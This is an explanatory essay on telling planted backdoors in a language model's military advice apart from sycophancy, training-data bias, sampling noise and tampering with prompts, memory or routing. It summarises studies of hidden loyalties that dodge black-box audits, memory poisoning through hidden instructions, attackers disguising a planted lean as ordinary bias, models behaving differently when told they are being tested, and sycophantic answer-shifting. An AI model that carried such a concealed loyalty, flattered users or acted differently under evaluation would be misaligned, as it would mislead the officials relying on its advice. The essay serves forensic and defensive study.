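# Telling triggered manipulation from sycophancy and training-data bias in a model's skewed advice

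## Skewed advice and what could have caused it

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Government staff use such models to summarise reports, draft briefings and compare options. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and says that Department of Defense contracts cover uses including intelligence analysis and strategic planning. A model's advice can persistently favour one side, and the possible causes range from sabotage to ordinary accidents of training. Investigators tell these causes apart mostly by running the model again under altered conditions and looking at what changes.

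In an invented case, a defence ministry uses a model to advise on border crises. An analyst describes a rival state, R, that has moved troops to a disputed frontier, and asks for a course of action. In 100 runs of this prompt, the model recommends standing down 30 times. The analyst then replaces R with S, a rival of similar strength, geography and history, and changes nothing else. In another 100 runs, the model recommends standing down 20 times. If the gap is real, R is the beneficiary, meaning the party that the skew favours. The gap may be due to chance, because two identical rates would produce one at least this wide roughly one time in ten. The 20 is also only a comparison figure, since nobody in the ministry knows how often a sound adviser would recommend standing down.

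### The candidate causes

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. When Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored models, it distinguished backdoors, which sit in the model's weights (the large tables of numbers that training produces), from ordinary malware, which sits in the code around a model. Many laboratory backdoors respond to an exact string of text, but the ministry would more likely face a semantic or contextual trigger. A semantic trigger depends on meaning (the rival is R, however the prompt describes it), while a contextual trigger depends on the situation, such as the date, the user's role or earlier turns of the conversation.

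A backdoor can make a behaviour more likely without producing it every time. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define the behaviour they planted as a measurable rise, relative to the unmodified model, in the probability of outputs that favour the beneficiary, occurring only when the activation condition is present. They trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to encourage users towards extreme acts on behalf of one politician when there was evidence that the user already held extreme views which would help that politician if acted on. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most one in 100 when they substituted other politicians. The ministry's 30 against 20 has the same form as their definition, but the difference is much smaller.

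Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. It has at least two forms, moving towards a claim in the prompt and dropping an answer when the user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) asked 13 versions of open models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and objected after a model had answered. Models that had received only the initial training on raw text already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models mostly did not drop an answer when the user objected, but every version that had gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant did. Developers can also make sycophancy worse by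 accident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model markedly more flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined badly.

The two prompts in the ministry case differ only in the rival's name, so sycophancy can explain the gap only if the model has some sign of what the analyst thinks about R in particular. This could be an earlier remark in the conversation or a saved note about the analyst's past work.

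Dataset bias is a slant that a model picks up from its training data without anyone having planted it. For example, the available writing about R may dwell on the damage from past confrontations, while the writing about S does not. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar problem, systematic ideological bias, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the model favours, say, one government's positions on all issues. The two can look identical from the outside, but they differ in how the text got into the training data.

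Random variation comes from the way models generate text. At each step the model assigns a score z to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. This drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the leading candidates:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

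If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the other at temperature 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. One early choice can steer the rest of a document, so small differences at the start may lead to opposite recommendations.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth measured this in a wargame set around the Taiwan Strait (*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, 2024). They drew 20 free-form recommendations at a time from each of five models, at temperature 1, and scored how far each pair differed in meaning. All five models gave substantively different advice to the same prompt, even when the researchers removed the country names. At temperature 0, rewording the prompt without changing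 its meaning could make most of the models more inconsistent than sampling had. The models are old now, but the finding applies directly to the ministry's comparison, because replacing R with S changes the wording as well as the state.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of a single prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The runs differed because the load on the server varied. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. After the researchers rewrote the relevant routines, all 1,000 runs matched, but few investigators will be able to do this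 with a commercial service. Temperature 0 can also hide the skew they are looking for. If a model advises standing down in 30% of sampled runs for R and 20% for S, it may well advise holding firm every time for both at temperature 0.

Tampering outside the weights leaves the model itself clean. Four places matter most:

- the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation;
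- retrieved documents, which the software looks up and adds to the prompt;
- memory, where an assistant stores facts and preferences between conversations;
- routing, where a service passes some requests to a different model from the one the user believes is answering.

Memory is the least familiar of these, and companies already target it. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button whose link carries a hidden instruction to remember a company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminals. The attempts' success varied between assistants and over time. A poisoned memory belongs to one user's account, so if the ministry's analyst had clicked such a link, a colleague could ask the same question and get an answer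 with no skew.

### Why one transcript fits every cause

Suppose the analyst's superiors see a single transcript in which R's troops are at the frontier and the model writes three paragraphs on the dangers of escalation, then recommends standing down. A backdoored model would write that, but so would a model trained on cautious writing about R, a sycophantic model responding to the analyst's reluctance to fight, or a clean model on one of the many runs in which it recommends standing down anyway.

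The ministry's own figures show that a single transcript is weak evidence of skew. If a clean model would recommend standing down in 20% of runs and the suspect model does so in 30%, one such recommendation is only 1.5 times as probable from the suspect model as from a clean one. About 20 of the 30 stand-down recommendations against R would have occurred without any skew, and a reader can't tell from the text which are the other 10. Advice can also be skewed without changing the recommendation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that when a staff member asks a model for policy options, one of them has to come first, and something determines which facts and arguments appear.

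The same difficulty arises in experiments where the cause is known. Lamerton and Roger used an automated auditor that was given both the politician and the activation condition, and they labelled the conversations by hand. Their smallest trained model showed the planted behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations. The untrained version of that model, which had no loyalty to anyone, produced loyal-looking output in 70%. Both models gave extreme answers to extreme prompts. The samples are small, but an investigator who had read only the transcripts could easily have identified the wrong model as the one with the planted loyalty.

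Even varieties of a single cause, such as sycophancy, are hard to tell apart from the text alone. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier using only the text identified the mode with 57.8% accuracy, while the modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from its fourteenth layer onward.

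### What each cause predicts

The causes should produce different results when an investigator changes something. In the table, the suspected condition is the presence of R, and "lean" means the extra tendency to recommend standing down.

| Cause | The user's stated view changes | R becomes S | Another model gets the question | The run is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with R as trigger | Little change, unless the trigger includes the user's view | Lean disappears | No lean, unless the models share weights or poisoned data | Lean recurs at a similar rate |
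| Sycophancy | Lean moves with the view and may reverse | Lean stays, if the user expresses the same view about S | Similar movement in most assistants, in differing amounts | Lean recurs at a similar rate |
| Dataset bias | Little change beyond ordinary sycophancy | Lean disappears if it concerns R; stays if it is general caution | Often a similar lean, where training data overlap | Lean recurs at a similar rate |
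| Random variation | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | Gap shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate |
| Tampering outside the weights | Little change, unless the inserted text refers to the user | Lean disappears if the inserted text or routing rule concerns R | Lean may follow altered text into the other model; a bare question shows none | Lean recurs only while the alteration is in place |

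So far the ministry has run one of the tests in the table. It changed R to S and the rate fell, which fits a backdoor, a bias in the data about R, a planted document about R or, with only 100 runs on each side, luck. Repeating the runs will help show whether the drop was luck, but it won't distinguish between the other three explanations. The backdoor and the dataset bias are hard to tell apart because they predict the same result in every test except the one on another model. Even that test may not separate them, since a backdoor can appear in both models if they share a poisoned source, and a dataset bias can appear in only one if the models learned from different libraries.

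The column for the user's view also separates the causes less cleanly than it appears to. In Lamerton and Roger's models the trigger was a fact about the user's opinions, so changing those opinions would switch off the planted behaviour, much as it would shift a sycophantic answer. An unchanged answer does not rule out sycophancy either. Yao and colleagues separate the push that a user's claim exerts from the lead that the model's own answer had beforehand, both measured in log-odds. The answer flips to the user's suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model can therefore give weight to the user's view every time and still never change its recommendation if its initial lead is large enough.

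### Access and records

An investigator's access determines which of these tests they can run. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. The ministry probably sits between the two. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a party that has the logs, system prompts, retrieval stores and records of tool use but neither the weights nor the training data. Its standard example is an organisation that deploys somebody else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead uses the term for partial access to a model's internals, and puts training data and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. It also observes that outside parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

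Grey-box access matters here because tampering outside the weights leaves its traces in exactly those records. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator needs in order to reconstruct an incident:

- the complete input, including the system prompt, the user's messages and any outside text that the software added;
- the exact version of the model and of the system around it;
- the settings, such as temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws);
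- the outputs of any tools the model used, and the state of those tools at the time;
- the model's responses and, where they exist, its written reasoning steps.

Each gap in the file leaves a particular explanation open. Without the full prompt, nobody can exclude a planted document or a poisoned memory. Without the model version, a replay (running the logged input again) may test a model that the developer has since updated. Without the temperature, the ministry cannot tell whether 30 in 100 is high for this model at the setting it used. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several research groups, says that these logs are extensive and unstructured, so somebody has to turn them into data before anyone can use them to answer a question.

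The records also expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A defence ministry might ask for such an agreement, and its own logs may then be the only ones.

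### Four claims that are easy to run together

An accusation that R sabotaged the ministry's model contains four claims:

1. The advice was skewed in R's favour.
2. The skew depends on a hidden condition.
3. Someone planted that condition.
4. A named party planted it.

Each needs more evidence than the one above it and doesn't automatically follow from it. Whether a difference in advice counts as skew depends on how closely R and S match. If R has nuclear weapons and S does not, more caution towards R may simply be good advice.

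A hidden condition can also arise by accident. Microsoft notes that benign failures in building a model could produce behaviour that seems normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions. Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to this. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The paper uses the term "secret loyalty" only for a disposition that somebody caused intentionally and did not disclose, so anyone who applies the term to the ministry's model is claiming that somebody deliberately caused its skewed advice.

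Conversely, a planted bias does not need a trigger. The ideological bias that Banerjee and Aarne describe is deliberate and always on. They rate it the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. A search for triggers would find nothing in such a model, so failing to find one does not rule out deliberate interference.

Identifying who was responsible is harder still, even with complete records. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Within about a day, the company found that someone had bypassed its normal review and altered the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change was to a few lines of readable text on xAI's own systems, yet Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI did not disclose who was responsible.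 In the ministry case, R is suspected because it benefits, but Banerjee and Aarne's list of possible attackers includes insiders and terrorist groups as well as states, and a third state that wanted the ministry to blame R could have planted the same lean.

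## The case for presuming ordinary bias from training data

If the gap between R and S persists when the ministry repeats its runs, the case for looking first at innocent causes is that they are common. Researchers who put foreign-policy questions to ordinary commercial models keep finding that the advice changes with the country named, whereas nobody has shown that planted backdoors are common in deployed advisers.

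Suppose, for illustration, that 5 out of 1,000 advisory models carry a planted lean, and that half of the other 995 lean by country anyway. An investigator who flags every model with a visible lean will flag about 503, of which 5, or 1%, are sabotaged. If attackers had reached 50 models, the share would still be only about 10%. Given the research on ordinary models, "half" seems reasonable, or even low. The number of planted models is a guess, and the rate is probably higher among defence ministries than among average customers, since attackers choose their targets.

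### Advice that changes with the country

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have run two large tests of this. The earlier one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), filled the country placeholders in 400 expert-written scenarios with real countries, which gave 66,473 questions for seven models. When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the models advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use it more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern mostly held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries had in common. They suggested that the difference might come from the models' training data, but did not test this.

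The second test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 9,514 prompts to eight newer models from American and Chinese developers, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the options ran from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The models chose a nuclear option, usually a threat, in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. The ministry's 10-point gap is unremarkable compared with these differences.

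Both tests assume that their models are clean, so using them as evidence of how clean models behave is somewhat circular. But a saboteur would have had to tamper with most of eight separately developed models, or with some source they all share, to produce the North Korean result.

Some of the differences may be sound advice, so Jensen and colleagues do not call them bias. Pakistan's posture does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the responses advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of escalation prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues had seen similar instability in free-form advice, although it fell somewhat when their prompt went on to describe a ship misfiring and causing casualties.

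In the 2025 test, the United States was one of the states that models most readily advised to use force, but in the 2026 test it was the state they least often advised to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The models and the question had both changed, so the results don't contradict each other. Even so, an investigator can't assume that a country's known lean will carry over to a new scenario.

These tests also differ from the ministry's case in that they change the state that the model is advising, while the ministry changed its opponent. Experiments on how models judge other states are closer. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate economic and security policies, and randomly varied which power supported each one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated identical policies substantially lower when the supporter was China or Russia than when it was the United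 States or the European Union. DeepSeek was the main exception. In their stated reasons, the models often treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of risk. A clean model could have similar associations with R, though it is hard to predict whether they would make its advice more cautious or more aggressive.

A model also does not simply side with its developer's country. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 United Nations resolutions. The United States had opposed 2,104 of these while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them. GPT-5, an American model, backed 96% of those 2,104, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, backed 36%.

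### Advice that changes with the situation

Models with no planted trigger also favor certain kinds of action in some scenarios. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. They ran the game ten times for each pairing of five models with three starting situations. All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the game, even when it began without conflict. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave safely, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. The other four did so at most 0.2% of the time.

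Those models are long out of date, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found a tendency to escalate in newer ones too. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns of play, even when losing. GPT-5.2 went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

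An investigator who saw only GPT-5.2's games might well suspect a contextual trigger, but smaller changes can have effects that look just as suspicious. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how willing 20 current models were, from 0 to 100, to start a war under 32 combinations of circumstances. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. It also changed which circumstances most influenced the answers. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the added sentence, and civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it.

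Language can change a model's advice even more sharply. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When that power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40% of 30 English runs and in none of 30 Japanese runs. A follow-up told the model which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language.

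Models from different developers can also react alike. In a simulation of the Greenland dispute in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), all eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. In the English-language games, stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near its starting level.

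These could all be false triggers, meaning inputs that reliably change a model's behaviour even though nobody planted them. If the ministry's model advises standing down more often only when the analyst writes in one language or mentions a deadline, that alone is not evidence of sabotage.

### How a lean gets in

Part of the explanation is that training text covers countries unevenly, and governments write some of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data available in Uyghur. It also finds that Russia's English-language state media covers international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrates on Ukraine. English training data about a crisis outside Ukraine may therefore include Russian state coverage but no Ukrainian equivalent.

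Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison covered 37 countries, according to Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026). Because it shows only a correlation, the researchers added a case study of China. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in answers about the war in Ukraine, which leaned more towards Russia in the languages of countries that gave Ukraine less aid relative to their GDP (a correlation of −0.71) and whose publics viewed Russia more favourably (0.57).

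Omissions from training text can also bias a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the multilingual model's developers filtered its Russian-language data because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's on certain topics. The views that remain online can look like a consensus. Academic writing may skew models in a less political way. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, but did not test whether this affected the models.

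Later assistant training is a second source of bias. Developers typically show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If the raters tend to find one country's conduct more reasonable, the model can learn that preference without anyone asking for it.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after the later stage of training. They described incidents between two countries and measured which country each model judged to have acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before this stage and favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, though if both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur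 by chance one time in eight.

The title overstates the result somewhat. The multiple-choice test may have missed preferences the models already had, and the scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which the researchers expected Chinese developers' models to lean most. So the study doesn't rule out that state media influenced the original text. But it does mean that a lean isn't suspicious just because it first appears after the later training.

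Censorship law is a third source of skew. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that models inherit from society and restrictions that a government imposes. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so the resulting skew is deliberate and is not strictly dataset bias. But the regulations are public and apply across companies, which makes them a much less alarming explanation than a secret attack on one ministry. Such restrictions might also have side effects on unrelated work, which is one proposed explanation for insecure code written by a DeepSeek model.

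### What ordinary bias should look like

If the ministry's model has picked up a general attitude to R, the attitude should appear well beyond frontier crises. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen favoured China in scenarios about export controls, espionage and airspace as well as sovereignty. Its average lean was almost the same on politically charged topics as on routine ones. Qwen also rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest of eight fictional states and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. The ministry should therefore test R and S in disputes over trade, spying and cyberattacks, and should not assume that an invented name is a neutral control.

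Ordinary bias should also survive changes in how the user frames the question. The direction of Qwen's lean stayed the same under three other wordings, although its size varied by up to about 30%. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut the lean by roughly half. This evidence is indirect because Bladon and Bent changed the wording and instructions, not the user's stated opinion. The ministry also needs to compare R with S under each framing. Chupilkin's sentence about testing moved the general level of willingness to fight by 13 points, and a shift like that could easily hide a steady gap between two countries or be mistaken for a change in it.

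Finally, models trained on similar data should often share the lean, as most did in the North Korean and endorsement results. This prediction is the least dependable, because an innocent lean can be limited to one model. Of the four Chinese-made models that Bladon and Bent tested, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

### An attacker can copy a known lean

A model that matches this pattern may still have been sabotaged, because the pattern is public. Jensen and colleagues have released the nuclear benchmark's scenarios, prompts and responses. An attacker could use this material to find which states unsabotaged models already treat differently, then train a model to exaggerate one of those differences across many topics and for every kind of user. The resulting bias would be broad, persist when questions are reframed, and resemble the bias of other models.

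An attacker who imitates ordinary bias can shift the advice only a little, because a bias far outside the normal range will start to stand out. But a small shift may be enough, since the ministry is worried about a gap of 10 points, the same as the gap between Pakistan and the United States in the nuclear benchmark. An attacker could also use a general bias to hide a conditional one. Once investigators have attributed the model's caution about R to its training data, they have less reason to check whether that caution doubles when the user is a minister.

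An attacker also doesn't have to touch the model. Waight and colleagues argue that states now have a stronger incentive to use their control of the media to shape what models produce. If R did this successfully, the ministry's model would have a real dataset bias that R intended, and the bias would be shared with other models and present in every test. Intent is also hard to establish when a bias comes from later training. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether a developer had aimed for a preference between countries or produced one by accident while training the model to be helpful.

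## The case for replaying inputs with one change at a time

An attacker can imitate a bias that models commonly have, so investigators can't determine what happened to the ministry's model just from how models usually treat countries. They can instead replay the logged request that produced the suspect advice, changing one feature at a time, and count how often the recommendation changes.

Replaying inputs with one change at a time requires no access to the weights and gives better evidence of cause than old records can. If the ministry compared past advice on R with past advice on S, the crises would also have differed in date, seriousness and analyst. In a replay, the investigators decide which runs name R, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the change they made. Another team with the same system can repeat the experiment and check the count.

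### Freezing the system

The investigators first need to restore the logged version of the model and the rest of its setup, then keep it all fixed. This includes replaying recorded tool outputs, because a live news search will return different articles next week.

They then run the original request unchanged, many times, to measure how often the model recommends standing down. It is best to mix the R and S runs in random order. If all the R runs are on Monday and all the S runs on Tuesday, an unannounced update on Monday night could produce the whole gap between their results.

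Each answer also has to be labelled by whether it recommends standing down. With hundreds of answers, another model will usually do this, and its mistakes will affect the result. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied why models refuse harmless requests, and used a small model to sort refusals from ordinary answers. Three experts then labelled 400 of the responses and found that the small model had wrongly counted 6 as refusals and missed no refusals. The ministry could run the same check, after blanking out the country names so that the labellers don't know which version they are reading.

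### Changing one element

The ministry needs to replace R with several control states, not just S, because S may be the unusual one. If the rate is also about 30% for two other comparable rivals, T and U, then the model is treating S differently, not R.

The ministry also needs to test edits that should make no difference, such as rewording a sentence about the weather at the frontier. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording alone can make advice less consistent, so the ministry has to measure how far harmless edits move the rate. If they often move it by 8 points, a 10-point drop is not very informative. The investigators can check whether the effect depends on a particular word by using R's formal name or describing R without naming it. They can vary the analyst's stated view in the same way, though the result is harder to interpret.

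Changing two things at once makes it unclear which one affected the model's advice. In a contest to find planted triggers, tushard found that several plausible theories failed after a change to a single word or punctuation mark (*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*).

### How many runs it takes

The ministry's first 200 runs prove very little. If the name made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 25%, and the standard error of the gap (roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce) would be:

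√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.061

The observed gap of 0.10 is about 1.6 standard errors from zero (z ≈ 1.6). The conventional threshold is 1.96, which chance alone would exceed in either direction only 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22, so the result is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as observed.

With 100 runs on each side, the ministry would detect a real gap between 20% and 30% only about 37% of the time. The chance of detecting a real effect is called the power of a test, and 80% is a common target. The number of runs needed in each condition is then:

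n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 0.84 is the term for 80% power. The ministry should use new runs and decide beforehand how many to do, because someone who keeps adding runs until z passes 1.96 will get a false positive far more than 5% of the time.

The requirement grows if the investigators don't know what they are looking for. Suppose they list 100 candidate changes, covering every name, date, job title and document in the log. Even if none of them matters, about five will pass the usual threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05%, which raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.48 and the number of runs to about 700 per condition. Smaller effects cost much more to find:

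| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition, one planned test | Runs per condition, 100 candidate changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 | about 190 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 | about 700 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 | about 2,600 |

Testing all 100 changes at 700 runs each takes 70,000 runs, plus 700 of the original input. A two-stage search would take about 32,000 in total. The investigators could screen every change with 290 runs at the ordinary threshold, then retest the six or so that pass with about 450 fresh runs each. However, a real trigger would have to pass both stages, and with 80% power at each, it would do so only 64% of the time.

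### Shrinking the input

Most of a long briefing probably doesn't affect the skew, so testing every detail separately is wasteful. Software engineers use a method called delta debugging, which automatically cuts a failing input down to a small part that still causes the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, tried it on crashes in the Mozilla web browser. In 139 automated test runs, it reduced 95 user actions to 3, and 896 lines of web page code to the one line responsible.

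Researchers have since carried the method over to neural networks. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) gives the standard stopping point, a "1-minimal" input, which still produces the outcome but stops doing so if any single element goes. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to trim the worked examples that people put in prompts. Zhou and colleagues used it to find the words that make a model refuse, with nothing more than ordinary access to the model's inputs and outputs:

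1. Split the prompt into two blocks.
2. Delete each block in turn and submit what remains.
3. If the model still refuses, keep the shorter prompt and continue from there.
4. If every deletion ends the refusal, split the prompt into twice as many blocks and try again.
5. Stop when the blocks are single units and none can go.

The procedure removes whole sentences first and moves to single words only when one sentence is left, because deleting arbitrary words produces gibberish. One model refused to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" The search isolated "kill", and the model answered when "terminate" replaced it. A search took about 14 calls to the model on average.

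The ministry's search would take far more runs than those of Zhou and colleagues, who used prompts averaging fewer than 20 words, ran them at temperature 0 and treated a single answer as decisive. The ministry is measuring a 10-point difference between two rates, so at every step it would have to run both the R and the S version of the shortened prompt about 290 times each. Fourteen steps would take roughly 8,000 runs. Errors would also accumulate, because if each step gives the right answer 95% of the time, all fourteen do so only about half the time. It would be sensible to cut by paragraph or by document, and to stop once the remaining text is short enough for a person to study.

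The surviving fragment also may not be the whole cause. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a minimal sufficient trigger and warn against treating it as the unique root cause, since one prompt can contain several such fragments and the search returns only one. When they reworded only that fragment, refusals fell by 86% on one set of harmless prompts but by only 52% on another. Some of the remaining refusals came from other sensitive words that the rewording left in place. A backdoor that responds to several cues, together or separately, would make the search even harder.

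### Confirming the result on fresh cases

The feature that ranks first in a long search will usually look stronger than it is. With 100 runs on each side, an observed gap must be about 12 points or more to pass the usual significance threshold. A real gap of 10 points can therefore pass only when chance makes it look larger, and later runs will tend to show a smaller gap.

Even 10,000 runs of one frontier crisis show only how the model handles that crisis. Once the investigators have settled on a suspected feature, they should write new scenarios and compare the R and S versions of each. They should also add R to scenarios that did not originally involve it. If R is responsible, the extra caution should disappear when they remove R and appear when they add it.

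Earlier tools for investigating backdoors relied on similar checks. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) describes one called ONION, which deletes words from a text and measures how much more predictable the rest becomes to a language model. This can expose an out-of-place word that an attacker has inserted, but a country's name would not stand out in a briefing about that country. As part of their own method, Liu and Zou ask a text classifier to quote the evidence for its label, then run it again on the quotations alone and on the text without them.

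The most elaborate of the older tools worked on images. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, took pictures that had set off a backdoor in an image classifier and split each into a clean picture and a trigger. For triggers that cover part of a picture, they modelled each pixel as a mixture:

captured image = clean image × (1 − m) + trigger × m

Here m runs from 0, where the trigger leaves the pixel unchanged, to 1, where it covers the pixel completely. The program starts with a rough guess at the trigger and subtracts it from the captured picture. An image generator turns the noisy remainder into a plausible clean picture, which the program subtracts from the captured picture to get a better estimate of the trigger. The program repeats this while checking that the classifier labels the cleaned picture correctly and that adding the trigger to other clean pictures produces the attacker's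 chosen label. The recovered triggers produced that label 96% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier tool, Februus.

BEAGLE needs the classifier, about ten captured attack images, 100 clean images and the attacker's target label. The ministry has only one suspicious case and no proof that it is an attack. A semantic trigger also can't be subtracted from a paragraph the way a patch of pixels can be subtracted from an image. The checks are easier to apply to text than the method of separating out the trigger.

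### Short prompts can hide a bias

Replacing the ministry's briefing with a two-line prompt about R and S to get a clean comparison is risky. Karvonen and Marks (2025) show why in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to decide which job applicants to interview, using real résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate.

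The models showed almost no bias in the simple version of the task. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 points. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. The largest difference in interview rates across all the tests was 12 points.

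The added details also interacted. The bias disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Investigators who added only the reasoning instruction might have concluded that it reliably removes the bias. They therefore need to repeat a comparison with more than one version of the rest of the prompt.

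Karvonen and Marks also used a single change to reject an explanation. They suspected that the diversity language in Meta's culture description was causing the bias, so they removed those phrases and kept the rest. The bias remained about as large, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

Very high or very low rates also make the effect of a change hard to detect. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate under the top-10% instruction, so the researchers had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition. The ministry would face the same difficulty if its model almost never recommended standing down in a shortened scenario, because swapping R for S could hardly lower the rate further.

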